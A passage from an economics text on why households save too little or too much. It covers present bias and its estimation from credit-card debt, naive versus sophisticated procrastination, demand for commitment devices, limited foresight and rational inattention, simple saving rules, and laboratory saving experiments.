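The exponential model underestimates both debt and wealth. Making its households more patient would increase their wealth but reduce their borrowing further. The estimation minimises a measure of misfit, which is 760 for the exponential model and 77 for the model with present bias. Both models fail a formal test of whether they match all sixteen figures to within sampling error, which is unsurprising because each has only two or three parameters to adjust.

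The estimate of β depends on using both kinds of evidence. Fitting wealth alone gives 0.76, and fitting card debt alone gives 0.48. Across a wide range of other assumptions, the estimate stays between about 0.3 and 0.8. Repeating the exercise for college graduates gives 0.79 with a standard error of 0.22, which is too imprecise to rule out that graduates have no present bias.

Estimates of β vary across other field studies. Laibson and colleagues list estimates of 0.36 for welfare recipients and 0.58 for unemployed people in Hungary. One study of payday-loan borrowers found 0.50, and another between 0.74 and 0.83. Ganong and Noel's data on spending during unemployment fit best if a quarter of households have a β of 0.5 and the rest 0.9. The estimates tend to be lower for people with low incomes. Poorer people may have a stronger bias, but the models may also leave out some of the pressures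 that lead them to borrow.

### Homeowners at their credit limit

Maxted and colleagues applied the same idea to American homeowners with credit cards, who had an average after-tax income of roughly $100,000. They simulated one set of households with exponential discounting and another with present bias, adjusting δ so that both sets had the same home equity as real households in 2016. Average card debt was 3% of income with exponential discounting and 9%, as in the data, with a β of 0.83. Matching home equity required a lower long-run discount rate for the present-biased households, 0.88% a year instead of 1.25%, so they were more patient about the distant future.

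In the model, present bias also left 12% of these households at their credit limit with no reserve, compared with 0.1% under exponential discounting. In the survey, about 11% of homeowners had less than two weeks' pay of credit left on their cards. Maxted and colleagues didn't adjust the model to match this figure, so the match is better evidence for present bias than the fit to average debt.

The present-biased households also consume more of a windfall. They consume 14% of an unexpected $1,000 within three months, compared with 4% for the exponential households. Most estimates from real households are between 15% and 25%. However, the model can't explain why some people with plenty of cash in the bank also spend windfalls quickly.

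The homeowners' β of 0.83 is much closer to 1 than the 0.53 from life-cycle data. The two estimates come from different samples, and their models also differ in how long the present lasts. Laibson and colleagues' model uses yearly periods, so its households treat the whole current year as the present, whereas in Maxted and colleagues' model the present lasts only an instant. Laibson and colleagues suspect that shorter periods would have given them a higher β. A value of β therefore means little unless the length of the period is also known.

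### Experiments with money and with effort

Experiments tend to find less present bias than these models do. Many offer people a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, but β applies to utility, and people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Ericson and Laibson credit the economist Frank Ramsey with making this point in 1928. Suppose someone who can borrow at 1% a month is offered either $100 now or $105 in a month. She should take the $105 even if she is desperate to spend, because she can borrow $100 today, repay $101 in a month and have $4 left over. Her choice therefore depends on the interest rate she faces, not on β.

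Effort is harder to move between dates than money. Laibson and colleagues report that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger tested college students in 2015 and estimated β at 0.97 for choices about money and 0.89 for choices about when to do unpleasant work. Two later experiments with similar tasks produced estimates of 0.83 and 0.82. We should therefore give little weight to money experiments that find no present bias. But such experiments must carry some information about saving. Goda and colleagues used money choices with a representative sample and found an average β close to 1, yet differences between individuals strongly predicted how much they had saved for retirement. One possible reason is that people who can't borrow cheaply do spend payments when they arrive.

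The effort experiments support a moderate present bias, and their results can't be due to mistaken assumptions about credit-card interest. Reserves depend heavily on the size of the bias. With β = 0.9, the saver in the worked example would put aside 7.0 against the risky income, compared with 11.2 for an unbiased saver. With β = 0.7, the saver would go into debt.

### Could ordinary impatience explain the same facts?

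In Kaplan and Violante's well-known model, households discount exponentially and still borrow heavily while holding illiquid wealth. They pay 6% to borrow and earn about 6.3% on illiquid wealth, so it makes sense to borrow and keep that wealth. When Laibson and colleagues put similar rates into their own model, their estimate of β rose to 1.04, and the evidence for present bias disappeared.

Their reply is that real credit cards cost much more than 6%, even after allowing for inflation and for people who never repay. Maxted and colleagues make the same criticism of exponential models whose interest rate is set to produce the right amount of borrowing. The reply is convincing about actual interest rates, but it means the case for present bias depends heavily on a few percentage points of interest.

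People also differ in how patient they are, but this can't explain why the people with card debt are themselves fairly wealthy. If impatient households ran up the card debt and patient ones owned the houses, averages would make each household look both patient and impatient. Laibson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting δ vary across exponential households. The misfit fell from 760 to 364, a large improvement but still much worse than the 77 they got by giving every household the same present bias.

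Households may also have needs the survey doesn't record. A family with a home and little cash might put a large vet's bill on a credit card, and a researcher who saw only the debt could mistake it for present bias. Laibson and colleagues' model already allows for bad luck with income, which can also push households into debt, yet its exponential households carry debt only about half as often as real ones. Adding surprise bills to the model would make them borrow more, although households that expect such bills would also keep more cash to pay them. The true β could therefore be higher than 0.53, but we can't tell from this model how much higher. Unrecorded needs are less likely to explain why spending falls when unemployment benefits end, since there is no reason for a family's needs to shrink on that date.

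Mistaken beliefs about interest rates may be a bigger problem for the estimates. Households that overestimate the return on their homes, or underestimate the cost of their cards, could choose to borrow and invest at the same time without any present bias. Laibson and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which exponential households earned 5% on illiquid wealth but expected more. The closer the expected return came to the interest rate on cards, the better the exponential model fitted the data. To the extent that mistaken beliefs explain card debt, better information about returns would change households' behaviour, but a household with present bias could know every rate exactly and still borrow.

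## Naive and sophisticated savers, and the demand for commitment

A present-biased saver ends up with less than she planned. Two savers with the same β can behave very differently, because only one who expects this shortfall will want help keeping to her plans.

### What people expect of themselves

Economists write β̂ ("beta-hat") for the β that a person expects to have in the future. A sophisticated person knows her own bias, so β̂ equals β. A naive person thinks she will have no bias from tomorrow on, so β̂ equals 1. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) added the partially naive person, who knows she will be biased but underestimates how much, so β̂ lies between β and 1.

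Naive savers complicate the division between preferences and limits on calculation, because they have a preference, present bias, and also mispredict their own future behaviour. When they save too little, poor foresight is therefore part of the reason.

### Putting off an automatic transfer

Suppose a woman wants to set up an automatic transfer into a savings account. Setting it up takes effort equivalent to losing 10 units of utility, and each day she delays loses her 1 unit of later benefit. She has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1. Without present bias, she would do it today, because waiting a day raises the total loss from 10 to 11. With present bias, she values the loss from waiting at only 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, which is less than 10, so she would rather do it tomorrow.

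If she is naive, she also believes she will do it tomorrow, because she expects to compare 10 with 11 then. The next day, she compares 10 with 7.7 again. She puts the job off every day, and after a year she has lost 365 units to avoid 10 units of effort.

If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will be just as reluctant tomorrow, so she considers how long the delay will really last. She tolerates a delay of at most four days, which feels like 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 and is still better than acting now. A delay of five days feels like 10.5, which is worse.

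We can work out when she acts by assuming a final deadline and reasoning backwards. She would act on the last day if she hadn't already, and she would wait on each of the four days before it. Five days before the deadline, waiting would delay the transfer by five days, so she would act. This pattern repeats every five days back to the present, so she always sets up the transfer within four days.

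Partial naivety is closer to full naivety than one might expect. Suppose she expects a β of 0.72. She predicts that her future self will tolerate a delay of three days but not four, because 0.72 × 14 is 10.08. If she puts the job off today, she expects to do it within four days, which she can accept. She reasons the same way every day, so she never does the job.

| β she expects to have (true β is 0.70) | Longest delay she expects to tolerate later | Result |
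|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (sophisticated) | 4 days | Acts within 4 days |
| 0.72 (partially naive) | 3 days | Never acts |
| 0.80 (partially naive) | 2 days | Never acts |
| 1.00 (naive) | 0 days | Never acts |

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some task that the person would put off forever. They also prove that, for almost any given task worth doing, someone close enough to sophisticated will do it. In this example, the threshold is a β̂ of about 0.714. The delay lasts forever only because the model is simple. Real people face deadlines and may eventually notice that their plans keep failing, although O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that they learn quickly or apply the lesson elsewhere.

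More choice can make procrastination worse. Suppose the bank offers a basic transfer that takes 2 units of effort to set up and gains 1 unit a day. Even a naive person sets it up today, because the effort and the lost day's gain from waiting until tomorrow would feel like 0.7 × (2 + 1) = 2.1 units, more than the 2 units of effort today. Then the bank adds a better plan, which takes 10 units of effort and gains 1.5 a day, and she can have only one of the two. Over several years the better plan is clearly worth more, so she chooses it. But waiting until tomorrow feels like 0.7 × (10 + 1.5) = 8.05 units, less than the 10 units of effort today, so she puts it off every day and ends up with neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a long menu of investments could in the same way keep employees from joining a retirement plan that they would have joined if it had a single option. They also show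 that people with more important goals can procrastinate more, because they make more ambitious plans.

### When self-knowledge lowers saving

Sophistication clearly helps when the unpleasant part of a task comes before the reward. *Doing It Now or Later* (Rabin and O'Donoghue 1999) shows that for such tasks, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people. When the reward comes first, as it does when people spend their savings, sophistication can make them act even sooner.

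Suppose someone with a β of 0.7 owns a bond that she can cash in only once. It is worth 10 units of utility this year, 13 next year and 17 the year after. If she still has the bond next year, she will cash it in, because she will prefer 13 at once to 0.7 × 17 = 11.9. If she is naive, she doesn't foresee this, so she keeps the bond this year expecting to get 17 and ends up with 13. If she is sophisticated, she knows that waiting will get her only 13, which is worth 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 to her now, so she cashes in the bond immediately and gets 10.

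So the person who understands herself better saves less, because she doesn't trust herself to wait. Locking the bond until the final year would change this. The 17 is worth 11.9 to the sophisticated owner today, so she would give up as much as 1.9 units today for the lock. The naive owner would pay nothing for it, because she already expects to wait.

### How much people foresee

Most of the evidence suggests that people are at least partly naive. Ericson and Laibson describe a study by Wong in which students said when they should ideally start revising for an exam and when they thought they would. On average, they expected to start about 2.5 days after the ideal date, but they started about two days later than they had predicted. Augenblick and Rabin found less awareness in an experiment with unpleasant tasks, estimating a β of about 0.8 and a β̂ close to 1.

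People also overestimate how often they will use a gym. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members on a flat fee paid about $17 per expected visit when they could have paid $10 a visit. Members who stopped going took a little over two months on average to cancel, while calibrations suggest that a sophisticated person would have cancelled within days. Cancelling is much like the automatic transfer, since it takes a small effort now and the loss grows with each day's delay.

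Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick studied saving among white-collar workers. Out of every 100 workers, 68 said they were saving too little, and 24 planned to raise their contributions within the next two months. After four months, only 3 of those 24 had done so.

Naivety about present bias would produce this pattern, but so would forgetting. Ericson and Laibson note that employees who attend a financial education seminar tend to change their saving almost immediately or not at all. Forgetting would explain why those who don't act within a few days never do, since someone who keeps weighing 10 against 7.7 has no particular reason to stop thinking about the job. Giving people longer to complete a task can also reduce the share who ever finish it, which fits poor memory better than present bias.

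Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Wong's students had presumably revised for many exams before. In a study by Fedyk, participants predicted other people's procrastination much more accurately than their own, so wishful thinking is plausibly part of the explanation. This difference may also be why voters who see no need to restrict themselves support compulsory pensions for everyone.

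### Commitment as a test

A commitment device lets a person restrict her own later choices. Someone who expects to follow her plans gains nothing from one and may be worse off with it. Wanting one is therefore evidence about why a person saves too little.

| Why the person saves little | Would she want a commitment device? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary impatience | No, because she is carrying out her plan |
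| Present bias, fully naive | No, because she expects to carry out her plan |
| Present bias, at least partly foreseen | Yes, if it would change what she does |
| Temptation that is unpleasant to resist | Yes, even if she would resist it anyway |
| A blurred view of the future | No, because she would want a clearer view instead |

Under Ericson and Laibson's classification of the theories, if people accept a restriction that brings them no advantage besides commitment, at least some of them probably foresee a problem of self-control. Those who refuse it may be impatient, naive or bad at calculating, and we can't tell which from their refusal.

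Accepting a restriction is clear evidence of a demand for commitment only if the restriction comes without other benefits, and few real restrictions do. The withdrawal penalty on an American retirement account, for example, comes with tax relief and often an employer's contribution, so people may open an account despite the penalty. Even an apparent act of self-control can be a sign of naivety. Someone who buys a small tub of ice cream may be limiting what she can eat tomorrow, or she may believe that she won't want any then.

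Researchers can partly avoid the problem by looking at what people do with an extra chance to complete a task. Freeman shows that the extra chance can make only a naive person finish later and only a sophisticated person finish earlier. The naive person can put the task off until the extra chance, while the sophisticated person may realise that she would do this and act sooner to prevent it.

### What happens when people are offered commitment

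Researchers have repeatedly found that some people accept such restrictions. Ericson and Laibson's examples include the commitment savings account that Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested in the Philippines. In an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch, about two thirds of students chose binding coursework deadlines with penalties for missing them.

Accepting a free restriction is fairly weak evidence of demand for commitment, because people may misunderstand the offer or think the researcher is recommending it. Willingness to pay for the restriction is stronger evidence. Schilbach offered rickshaw drivers in India, many of whom drank heavily, a choice between unconditional payments and payments that required sobriety. About a third chose the sobriety condition even though it meant giving up about 10% of their daily income. Casaburi and Macchiavello, and separately Beshears and colleagues, found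 that a large majority of participants would pay for commitment.

These are exceptions. Ericson and Laibson report that the typical participant in such experiments will pay nothing for commitment, and that businesses rarely sell pure commitment. The two economists can think of only a handful of such products, such as software that blocks distracting websites, and none seems to be widely used.

*Time-Inconsistency and Saving* (Jones and Mahajan, 2015) reports a field experiment that tested for present bias in saving among low-income Americans without relying on a demand for commitment. The experiment began with 833 clients of a non-profit tax service in New York. Their average income was about $17,600 and their average federal tax refund was about $2,500, so the refund was probably the largest payment many of them would receive that year. The researchers offered them an account that locked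 up part of the refund for eight months and added 50 cents for each dollar saved above $300, up to a limit.

Three of the six experimental groups decided whether to save when they filed their taxes, around February. One of these groups received no further incentive, one received an extra $50 immediately for saving, and one received the $50 eight months later. The other three groups first committed in December to either saving or not saving. They earned a reward if they followed through, but they could still change their minds. Two of these groups also received $50 for committing to save, one in February and the other about eight months later.

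Jones and Mahajan found that the date of the $50 mattered much more in February, when one of the dates was the present, than in December, when both were in the future, as present bias predicts.

| When people decided | No extra $50 | $50 around February | $50 about eight months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| December: share committing to save | 37% | About 70% | About 70% |
| February: share saving | 43% | 100% | 64% |

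The researchers estimated a β of 0.34 over the eight months, which would be a severe present bias. But the February figures cover only the 9% of the original sample who came back to the tax site, about 75 people across all six groups. When the researchers allowed for possible differences between those who dropped out and those who returned, they could no longer rule out a β of 1, which would mean no present bias. The result is suggestive at best, although the usual objection to experiments with money is weaker here because people on low incomes probably find it harder to borrow.

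The experiment offers little evidence that non-binding commitments increase saving. Among people the researchers reached by phone, 24% to 36% of those in the commitment groups saved, compared with 13% to 17% in the other groups. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the commitment groups could also earn larger rewards.

### Why someone with present bias might refuse

Naivety is the most obvious reason for weak demand for commitment, and partial naivety may also lead people to choose commitments that are too weak. The woman in the earlier example plans a year ahead to wait for 13 units of utility, then takes 10 a day earlier when the time comes. At that point the 13 feels like 9.1, so she needs a penalty of more than 0.9 to make her wait. If she expects her β to be 0.75, she predicts that the 13 will feel like 9.75 and thinks a penalty of 0.3 will be enough. She signs up for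 it, takes the 10 anyway and incurs the penalty. This leaves her with 9.7, which is worse than the 10 she would have had if she had been fully naive and never signed.

She could avoid this by choosing a much larger penalty, but she may one day have a good reason to take the money early. Ericson and Laibson stress that uncertainty can make commitment a bad idea even for someone who knows her bias exactly. Suppose there is a 40% chance of an emergency that makes the early money worth 20 units instead of 10, while the later money is still worth 13.

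Without commitment, she takes the early money in both cases and gets 14 on average. If she locks the money up completely, she always gets 13, so she is better off refusing the lock. A penalty of 1 for taking the money early is better than either. In normal times, taking it early would leave her with 9, which is less than the 9.1 she values waiting at, so she waits and gets 13. In an emergency, she pays the penalty and gets 19, which brings her average to 15.4. A complete lock would be better than no commitment only if the chance of an emergency were below 30%.

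A saver who turns down a strict commitment account may therefore be fully aware of her present bias and still be making the right choice. This matters especially for a liquid buffer, which people hold for emergencies. The ideal contract would release the money only for real emergencies, but a bank can't easily check whether a withdrawal is for a broken boiler or a holiday.

People may also need new commitments less than the theory suggests. Ericson and Laibson point out that retirement accounts already serve as commitments, as do the deadlines and progress reports that employers impose. Someone with most of her wealth in a pension has already locked up the money she is least likely to need soon. She might need the rest at short notice, so she has good reason to keep it accessible even if she knows she will be tempted to spend it.

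## How limited computation can lower saving or raise it

Someone who cares fully about the future but can't picture it clearly may behave like someone who cares less about it. Gabaix and Laibson (2022) call this as-if discounting in *Myopia and Discounting*. In their model, limited calculation alone can make a patient agent look impatient. But the same limit can also make an agent prepare too much, and in other models it increases precautionary saving.

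### A patient agent with a blurred view

The agent in Gabaix and Laibson's model is perfectly patient, so it values a unit of utility in ten years as much as one today. But it doesn't know how much utility a future event will bring. It starts with a prior with mean m and variance v, which is its belief about events of that kind before it thinks about this one.

The agent then imagines the event and gets a signal equal to the true value plus a random error. The error averages zero, but its variance grows in proportion to how far away the event is. For an event t periods away, the variance is a × t × v, where v is the prior variance and a is the ratio of the error variance one period ahead to v.

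If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate weights the signal and the prior by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The weight on the signal is

D(t) = (1/atv) / (1/atv + 1/v) = 1/(1 + at)

and the best estimate is

m + D(t) × (signal − m)

Because the errors average zero, the agent's average estimate is m + D(t) × (true value − m). In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a is 0.1 and m is 1. For an event ten periods away, D is 1/2, so the average estimate is halfway between the prior mean and the true value. On average, the agent values an event worth 3 at 2 and an event worth 0.5 at 0.75.

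If the prior mean is zero, the average estimate is D(t) times the true value, which looks like discounting. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who assumed the agent was discounting and estimated its discount function from its choices would get D(t). With a = 0.1, the apparent discount rate would be 10% per period for immediate events and 5% for events ten periods away.

Because this rate falls with distance, the agent also tends to change its mind as events get closer. The earlier example, with a prior mean of zero and a = 0.5, offered 10 units of utility today or 13 tomorrow. A year in advance, the agent's estimates average about 0.05 for the 10 and 0.07 for the 13, so it leans towards waiting. When the day comes, it values the 13 at 8.7 on average, so it usually takes the 10. Its preferences stay the same and only its estimates change, so it isn't giving in to temptation and has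 no reason to pay for a commitment device.

The model reproduces the beta-delta formula exactly if the error is zero for the present and equally large for every future date. D is then the same for all future dates and plays the role of β, while δ is 1. If the error variance were 43% of the prior variance, β would be 0.7. The estimates of β from card debt could therefore partly measure imprecise foresight, and the next section covers experiments designed to separate it from present bias.

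### More computing power, and different priors

An agent with more computing power should look more patient. If it simulates an event twice, with independent errors, and averages the results, the error variance halves. In the example, *a* falls to 0.05 and D(10) rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the agent values the event worth 3 at 2.33 instead of 2. With unlimited simulations, as-if discounting would disappear, but a real preference for the present would remain.

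Gabaix and Laibson cite Blanchard and Hayden's work with monkeys. In an abstract computer task, the monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, but in a foraging task with similar timing, they showed very little discounting. A fixed level of impatience can't easily explain this difference. Blanchard and Hayden attribute it to the animals' trouble understanding the abstract task.

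Whether the agent saves too little or too much depends on its prior. Suppose a patient agent with logarithmic utility earns 100 today and 100 tomorrow, and must pay a bill of 60 tomorrow. With perfect foresight, it would save 30 today and spend 70 in each period. But it doesn't know the exact size of the bill, so it saves half of its best estimate.

| Bill the agent expects before thinking | Average saving if D = 1/2 | Average saving if D = 2/3 |
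|---|---|---|
| 20 (optimistic) | 20 | 23.3 |
| 60 (accurate) | 30 | 30 |
| 100 (pessimistic) | 40 | 36.7 |

A pessimistic agent saves too much, and extra computing power leads it to save less. So we can't predict whether better planning will raise or lower an agent's saving without knowing its initial beliefs.

Gabaix and Laibson argue that the prior mean will often be close to zero, partly because good and bad events are both common. An agent with such a prior underreacts to large events. Their example is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Most potholes are small, so she expects damage of 1, but this one will do damage of 4. The variance of the error in her signal is nine times the prior variance, so she gives the signal a weight of only 1/10 and estimates the damage at 1.3 on average. She would lose 2 by avoiding the pothole, so she drives on and loses 4. If she had expected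 potholes to do damage of 5, she would have avoided this one, but she would also have lost 2 each time she avoided a pothole that does damage of only 1.

An agent with an accurate prior saves too little for unusually large bills and too much for unusually small ones, but its estimates are right on average. Imprecise foresight therefore doesn't produce general undersaving unless the agent's prior estimate of its bills is also too low.

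Gabaix and Laibson derive general impatience from an assumption of this kind. When they extend the model to choices such as how much to spend, the agent initially believes that extra spending in the future is as likely to lower its utility as to raise it, so it undervalues future money. If D is 0.75 for tomorrow, a patient agent that sees no risk in its income behaves like the impatient agent in the first table and borrows 14.3. But most people know, without imagining next year in detail, that money will be about as useful then as it is now. Someone who starts from that belief has much less reason to undersave.

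### Planning only part of the way

An agent can also reduce the effort of planning by leaving out distant years. *To Plan, or Not to Plan?* (Cottle Hunt, Neumuller and Shivdasani, 2022) models households that choose each year how far ahead to plan, where a longer plan takes more effort. They ignore income and spending beyond that horizon. They expect to stick to the plan, although they may choose a different horizon the following year.

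In the simulations, young households plan about 25 years ahead on average, which is not far enough to include retirement. They start planning for it in middle age and retire with just over half the wealth they would have had if they had always planned to the end of their lives.

A short planning horizon can lower saving if income will fall beyond it, or raise saving if income will rise. Suppose someone earns 100 in each of two periods and nothing in a third, with no interest or impatience. If her plan covers only the first one or two periods, she saves nothing in the first. If it covers all three, she spends 66.7 a period and so saves 33.3 in the first. But if she were going to earn 200 in the third period, the full plan would be to spend 133.3 a period, so she would borrow 33.3 in the first. With the shorter plan she would still spend exactly what she earns, so she would save more than under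 the full plan.

In Cottle Hunt and colleagues' model, households know exactly what they will earn, so the model can show how much they save but not how they respond to risk. The result also depends on where zero falls on the utility scale. Each extra year in a household's plan adds that year's utility to the total, so the zero point affects which planning horizon is best. In a standard life-cycle model with a fixed lifespan, the zero point makes no difference.

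The effort of planning may matter only for some kinds of income. In Boutros (2023), *Windfall Income Shocks with Finite Planning Horizons*, households plan for ordinary ups and downs in income in the standard way, which includes precautionary saving. When they receive a windfall, they have to make a new plan and choose how long to spread the money over. Planning further ahead takes more effort. A small windfall isn't worth much effort, so they spend it quickly, but they spread a large one over a long time.

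Boutros estimated the planning costs from US stimulus payments in 2008. The third of households with the smallest payments relative to income received about 11% of a month's income and spent all of it within three months. The third with the largest received roughly half a month's income and spent only half of it in that time. The households that spent everything had the highest incomes, so a lack of cash can't explain their behaviour. Planning costs could help explain why people with plenty of cash also spend windfalls quickly, which Maxted and colleagues' model couldn't. However, the higher-income households may have differed from the others in more than their planning.

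When planning takes this kind of effort, a household can still have a reserve, but it misses small opportunities to add to it and loses little each time.

### Treating ignorance as risk

Unlike the agents discussed so far, an agent that allows for its own ignorance can save more because of it. Suppose an agent earns 100 today, can borrow, and is perfectly patient. Its income tomorrow is already fixed at either 50 or 150, with equal chance, and it could find out which if it had enough attention to spare.

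| Agent | Saves if the income is 50 | Saves if the income is 150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the income | 25 | −25 | 0 |
| Doesn't know, and plans on 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't know, allows for both, logarithmic utility | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Doesn't know, allows for both, quadratic utility | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Not knowing the income raises average saving only if the agent allows for both possible incomes and is prudent in Kimball's sense. The result also depends on the agent being able to borrow. If it can't, it saves either 25 or nothing when it knows the income, an average of 12.5, which is slightly more than the 11.2 it saves when it doesn't.

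Models of rational inattention assume that people have a limited capacity to process information and choose what to use it on. *The Rigidity of Choice* (Tutino, 2008) applies this assumption to a consumer who isn't sure how much money she has. She can take in only so many bits of information each period, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. As a result, her spending can't follow her wealth exactly. Tutino compares her to someone buying lunch who looks in his wallet because going to the bank to check his exact balance would take too long.

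If she is risk-averse, her main worry is spending as if she were rich when she is poor. She therefore keeps her spending low until she is confident that she can afford more, and in the meantime her unspent income builds up. Bad news about her income makes her cut back at once and stay cautious for longer than a fully informed consumer would. Good news has a weaker effect, so on balance she saves more. But once she learns that she is rich, she spends more and pays less attention, until she finds that her account is nearly empty and starts saving again.

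Much of the earlier work assumed quadratic utility, which rules out this motive. The published version, *Rationally inattentive consumption choices* (Tutino, 2013), also finds that consumers react faster and more strongly to losses of wealth than to gains. *Rationally Inattentive Consumer*, by Civelli, Deck and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which behaviour was largely in line with the theory.

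Luo, Nie and colleagues (2014), in *What We Don't Know Doesn't Hurt Us*, derive a formula for the size of the effect. Their agents are prudent and see their total resources, including expected future earnings, only through a noisy signal. Each period, new information removes a share θ of their uncertainty. At a given interest rate r, limited attention multiplies their precautionary saving by

θ / (1 − (1 − θ)(1 + r)²)

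With full attention, θ and the multiplier are both 1. At an interest rate of 3%, the multiplier is 1.06 if θ is 0.5 and 1.32 if θ is 0.2. So an agent that resolves only a fifth of its uncertainty each period does about a third more precautionary saving than a fully attentive one. If the interest rate were zero, the multiplier would be 1 for any θ. In this model, inattention raises saving because the agent's mistakes about its wealth grow with interest until it discovers them.

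The extra saving also disappears when all households become less attentive, rather than just one. The only asset in Luo and colleagues' model is loans between households, so one household can save only if another borrows. When all of them become less attentive, the interest rate falls until total saving is back to zero. With their estimates of US income risk, reducing attention (θ) from 1 to 0.2 lowers the rate from 2.95% to 2.77%.

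When the return on savings is uncertain, prudence doesn't always lead people to save more. The uncertainty gives them a reason to save more to protect their future spending, but it also makes saving less attractive. A patient agent with 100 to divide between today and tomorrow saves 50 if it is sure that savings will keep their value. If it thinks savings are equally likely to shrink or grow by half, the amount it saves depends on its relative risk aversion.

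| Relative risk aversion | Saves if the return is certain | Saves if savings may shrink or grow by half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 48.3 |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 56.6 |

*Optimal Amount of Attention to Capital Income Risk* (Yin, 2018) assumes a value above 1, so agents who follow their investments less closely are less certain about them and save more. In the model, mistakes hurt richer people less, so they follow their investments less closely and save at a higher rate. In US survey data from 2016, wealthier households were less likely to follow their investments and wanted larger emergency savings relative to their income. This fits the model, but wealthy households may want more savings for many other reasons.

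### What an agent does about the things it can't see

These models give different results mainly because their agents handle the unseen part of the future differently. Some agents leave it out or replace it with a single estimate, and their saving depends on whether that estimate is too optimistic. Others treat it as a risk, which usually leads them to save more if they are prudent. These agents are "self-aware" in Kreps's sense, and the stockpiling claim holds for them.

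An agent can save extra because it is uncertain and still save too little. In the bill example, the optimistic agent's best estimate is 40, but the bill will be 60, so it needs to save 30. If it plans on exactly 40, it saves 20. If it recognises that, as far as it can tell, the bill is equally likely to be 20 or 60, it saves 22.4. Accounting for its uncertainty makes it save more, as the stockpiling claim predicts, but still less than it needs.

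### Simple saving rules

A bounded agent doesn't have to solve the whole problem badly. It could follow a simple rule. Winter, Schlafmann and Rodepeter (2011), in *Rules of Thumb in Life-Cycle Saving Decisions*, compared three rules with the optimal plan by simulating 100,000 households under each:

- Spend all of this period's income.
- Estimate total resources for the rest of life, and spend the amount that could be kept up every year.
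- Spend up to the income you expect, save part of anything above it, and draw on those savings when income is low.

The economist Angus Deaton devised the last rule, the only one of the three with a precautionary motive. Under it, someone who expects an income of 100 and receives 150 saves part of the extra 50. If she receives 70 the next year, she uses her savings to keep her spending close to 100.

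Winter and colleagues measure the loss from following a rule as the percentage by which a household would have to raise its spending, in every year and every circumstance, to be as well off as with the optimal plan. When income is certain, the loss is generally below 1%. When income varies randomly from year to year, the loss is between 15% and 25% for households that spend everything, depending on education, and less than 10% for those that follow either of the other two rules. When changes in income are permanent, the loss from those two rules is still mostly below 10%.

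These losses are small considering how little calculation the rules require, but a household that loses 10% still loses a lot over a lifetime. The household also has to choose the right rule, since Deaton's works best when income changes are temporary and the lifetime-resources rule works best when they are permanent. All three rules do very badly when income changes are permanent and relative risk aversion is 9 instead of 3, so the people who most want protection from risk lose the most by using a simple rule.

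Deaton wanted his rule to be simple enough that people could have found it by trial and error, but that could take far longer than a lifetime. Suppose one rule is 5% better than another, while luck makes the results of either vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 20%. A household would have to try each rule for 128 years for the difference to be twice its standard error, even if every year were an independent test. Learning how much to save for retirement this way is even harder, because most people retire only once. A software agent could practise on thousands of simulated lifetimes, if the simulations resembled the world it would later act in.

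People can also copy a rule from their parents, an employer or a financial adviser. Winter and colleagues cite a survey by Binswanger and Carman in which planners, users of rules of thumb and unsystematic savers each made up about a third of households. The rule users had accumulated about as much wealth as the planners.

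## Experiments that separate temptation from miscalculation

A researcher who sees only a household's accounts can't tell whether it misjudged how much to save or knew the right amount and spent the money anyway. She can separate these explanations in a laboratory, where she sets how risky a participant's income is and how many points each amount of spending earns, and can therefore calculate the best plan exactly. If she also pays out all the points in cash at the end of the session, spending early doesn't get participants their reward any sooner. A participant who still saves too little has probably miscalculated.

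### Learning to save for money

Brown, Chua and Camerer ran one experiment with money to look for miscalculation and another with cola to look for temptation (*Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments*, 2009). Brown describes both in detail in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (2008).

In the money experiment, 72 students from Caltech and the National University of Singapore each went through seven simulated lifetimes of 30 periods. Income tended to grow by 5% a period but varied at random, about five times as much as American incomes do. Participants couldn't borrow, and their savings earned no interest.

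Spending earned points, but it also raised the standard of living that a participant was used to, which reduced the points earned from later spending. The best plan was therefore to spend little at first, to save for periods of low income and to avoid expensive habits. In one example, a participant following this plan would have cash worth about six times a period's income by period 20, and would then start to reduce that balance.

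Half the students had only their own experience to learn from. In their first lifetime, they spent much more than they should have until about period 20. By the fourth lifetime, the average student's score was about 80% of the optimum, and spending no longer differed significantly from the best choice given what the student had already saved.

The other 36 students also received the records of three earlier participants: the highest earner, the lowest earner and one picked at random. They did about as well in their first lifetime as the students who learned alone did in their fourth to seventh. Across all seven lifetimes, their spending was about 24% closer to the best choice than the other group's. The highest earner was not a good model, because that participant overspent for the last 20 periods and still did well only through lucky income. However, the students with records took part after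 the others and faced different random incomes, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

*Precautionary saving and social learning across generations*, by Ballinger, Palumbo and Wilcox (2003), also found that people learn to save from others. Participants belonged to three-member "families", in which the second and third members could watch or talk to the one before them. Later generations did significantly better than earlier ones. According to Brown, later work by Ballinger and colleagues suggests that most participants in such tasks plan only two or three periods ahead.

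These students learned much faster than the earlier estimate of 128 years per saving rule would suggest. They had more information than trial and error provides, because a screen showed how many points each amount of spending would earn and how much cash it would leave. They could try several amounts before choosing one.

The money experiment is good evidence that miscalculation can lower the level of saving. It is weaker evidence about how saving responds to risk, because no student had a safe income for comparison. Some students may have allowed properly for bad luck but overlooked the downside of getting used to high spending.

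### Thirsty savers

In the cola experiment, 52 Caltech students played the same game for five lifetimes. In the third they earned sips of a soft drink, at 1 ml for every 2 points, and in the other four they earned money. Brown and colleagues had asked them not to drink anything for four hours beforehand and gave them salty snacks when they arrived. Each period lasted a minute, and a pump delivered up to 20 ml at a time.

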